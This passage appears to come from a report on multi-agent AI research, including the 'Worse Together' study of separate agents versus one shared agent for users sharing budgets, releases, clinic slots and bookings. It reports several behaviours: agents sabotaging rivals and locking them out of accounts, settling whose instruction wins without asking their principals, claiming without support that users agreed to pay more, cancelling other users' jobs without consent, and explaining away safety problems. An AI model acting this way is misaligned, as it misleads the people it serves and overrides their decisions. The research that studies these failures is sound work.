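The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and some locked the others out of their accounts. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those runs one agent had first shut out the others.

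This was partly a failure of delegation. Each agent had a genuine instruction and enough access to stop its rivals, but no rule established whose instruction took priority. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled this with a speed contest, and the losers gave up their original tasks. That ended the conflict peacefully, but the agents chose which instruction to follow without asking the people who had given the instructions.

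### When each agent serves a different person

In everyday use, agents will often have different goals because they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. The study tested five models in 77 scenarios, normally running each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

The scenarios covered four kinds of shared resource. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and programmers had to get their fixes into a release before a deadline. Patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking. The table shows average results for the first three, where the separate agents could exchange messages:

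| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The budget and release figures are shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent met one user's specific request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

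The separate agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. At least one agent did this in 58% of the group orders and bookings with Opus 5, and 53% with Sonnet 5. For instance, an agent might report that a traveller had agreed to pay more when she had said nothing about it. A language model identified these claims, and the researchers didn't compare its judgements with those of people, so the rates are uncertain. They also didn't establish that the claims caused the worse results. But nothing like Lean can reject a false claim of this kind, and the traveller may not see it before her agent pays.

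The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the request was in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues therefore added a program that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed cases, Opus 5 met the request in 73.1% of them with this check and 45.5% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

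The clinic's agents sometimes failed even when one of them had the information it needed. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had all the relevant facts for 80% of the patients Opus 5 failed to book in time. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's overall success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's rate was 84.3%.

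### Who may change another user's work

In the computing-budget tests, the tools let agents stop or shrink other users' jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. A language model judged whether the other agents had consented. Runs with this interference usually produced a better total result than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at the total might favour agents that override other people's decisions.

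Other agents did too little. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. They added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value from the budget. Groups of four and eight then did better than the single agent with the Claude models. In one version, only the lead could change jobs, which also prevented the other agents from interfering with one another.

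In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found a similar safety problem across two software projects and ten consulting tasks. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore problems or explain them away. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety did, as did having a coordinator publish safety requirements.

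These success rates don't measure the loss of privacy when one agent serves everyone. The single agent does well partly because it reads every user's request, which data fencing tries to prevent. In one group order, a user needed to eat early because of a medication schedule. A separate agent could pass on the mealtime and keep the reason private, whereas a shared agent would know both. A lead could also work from the mealtime alone, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups of agents that form on their own may not have a lead.
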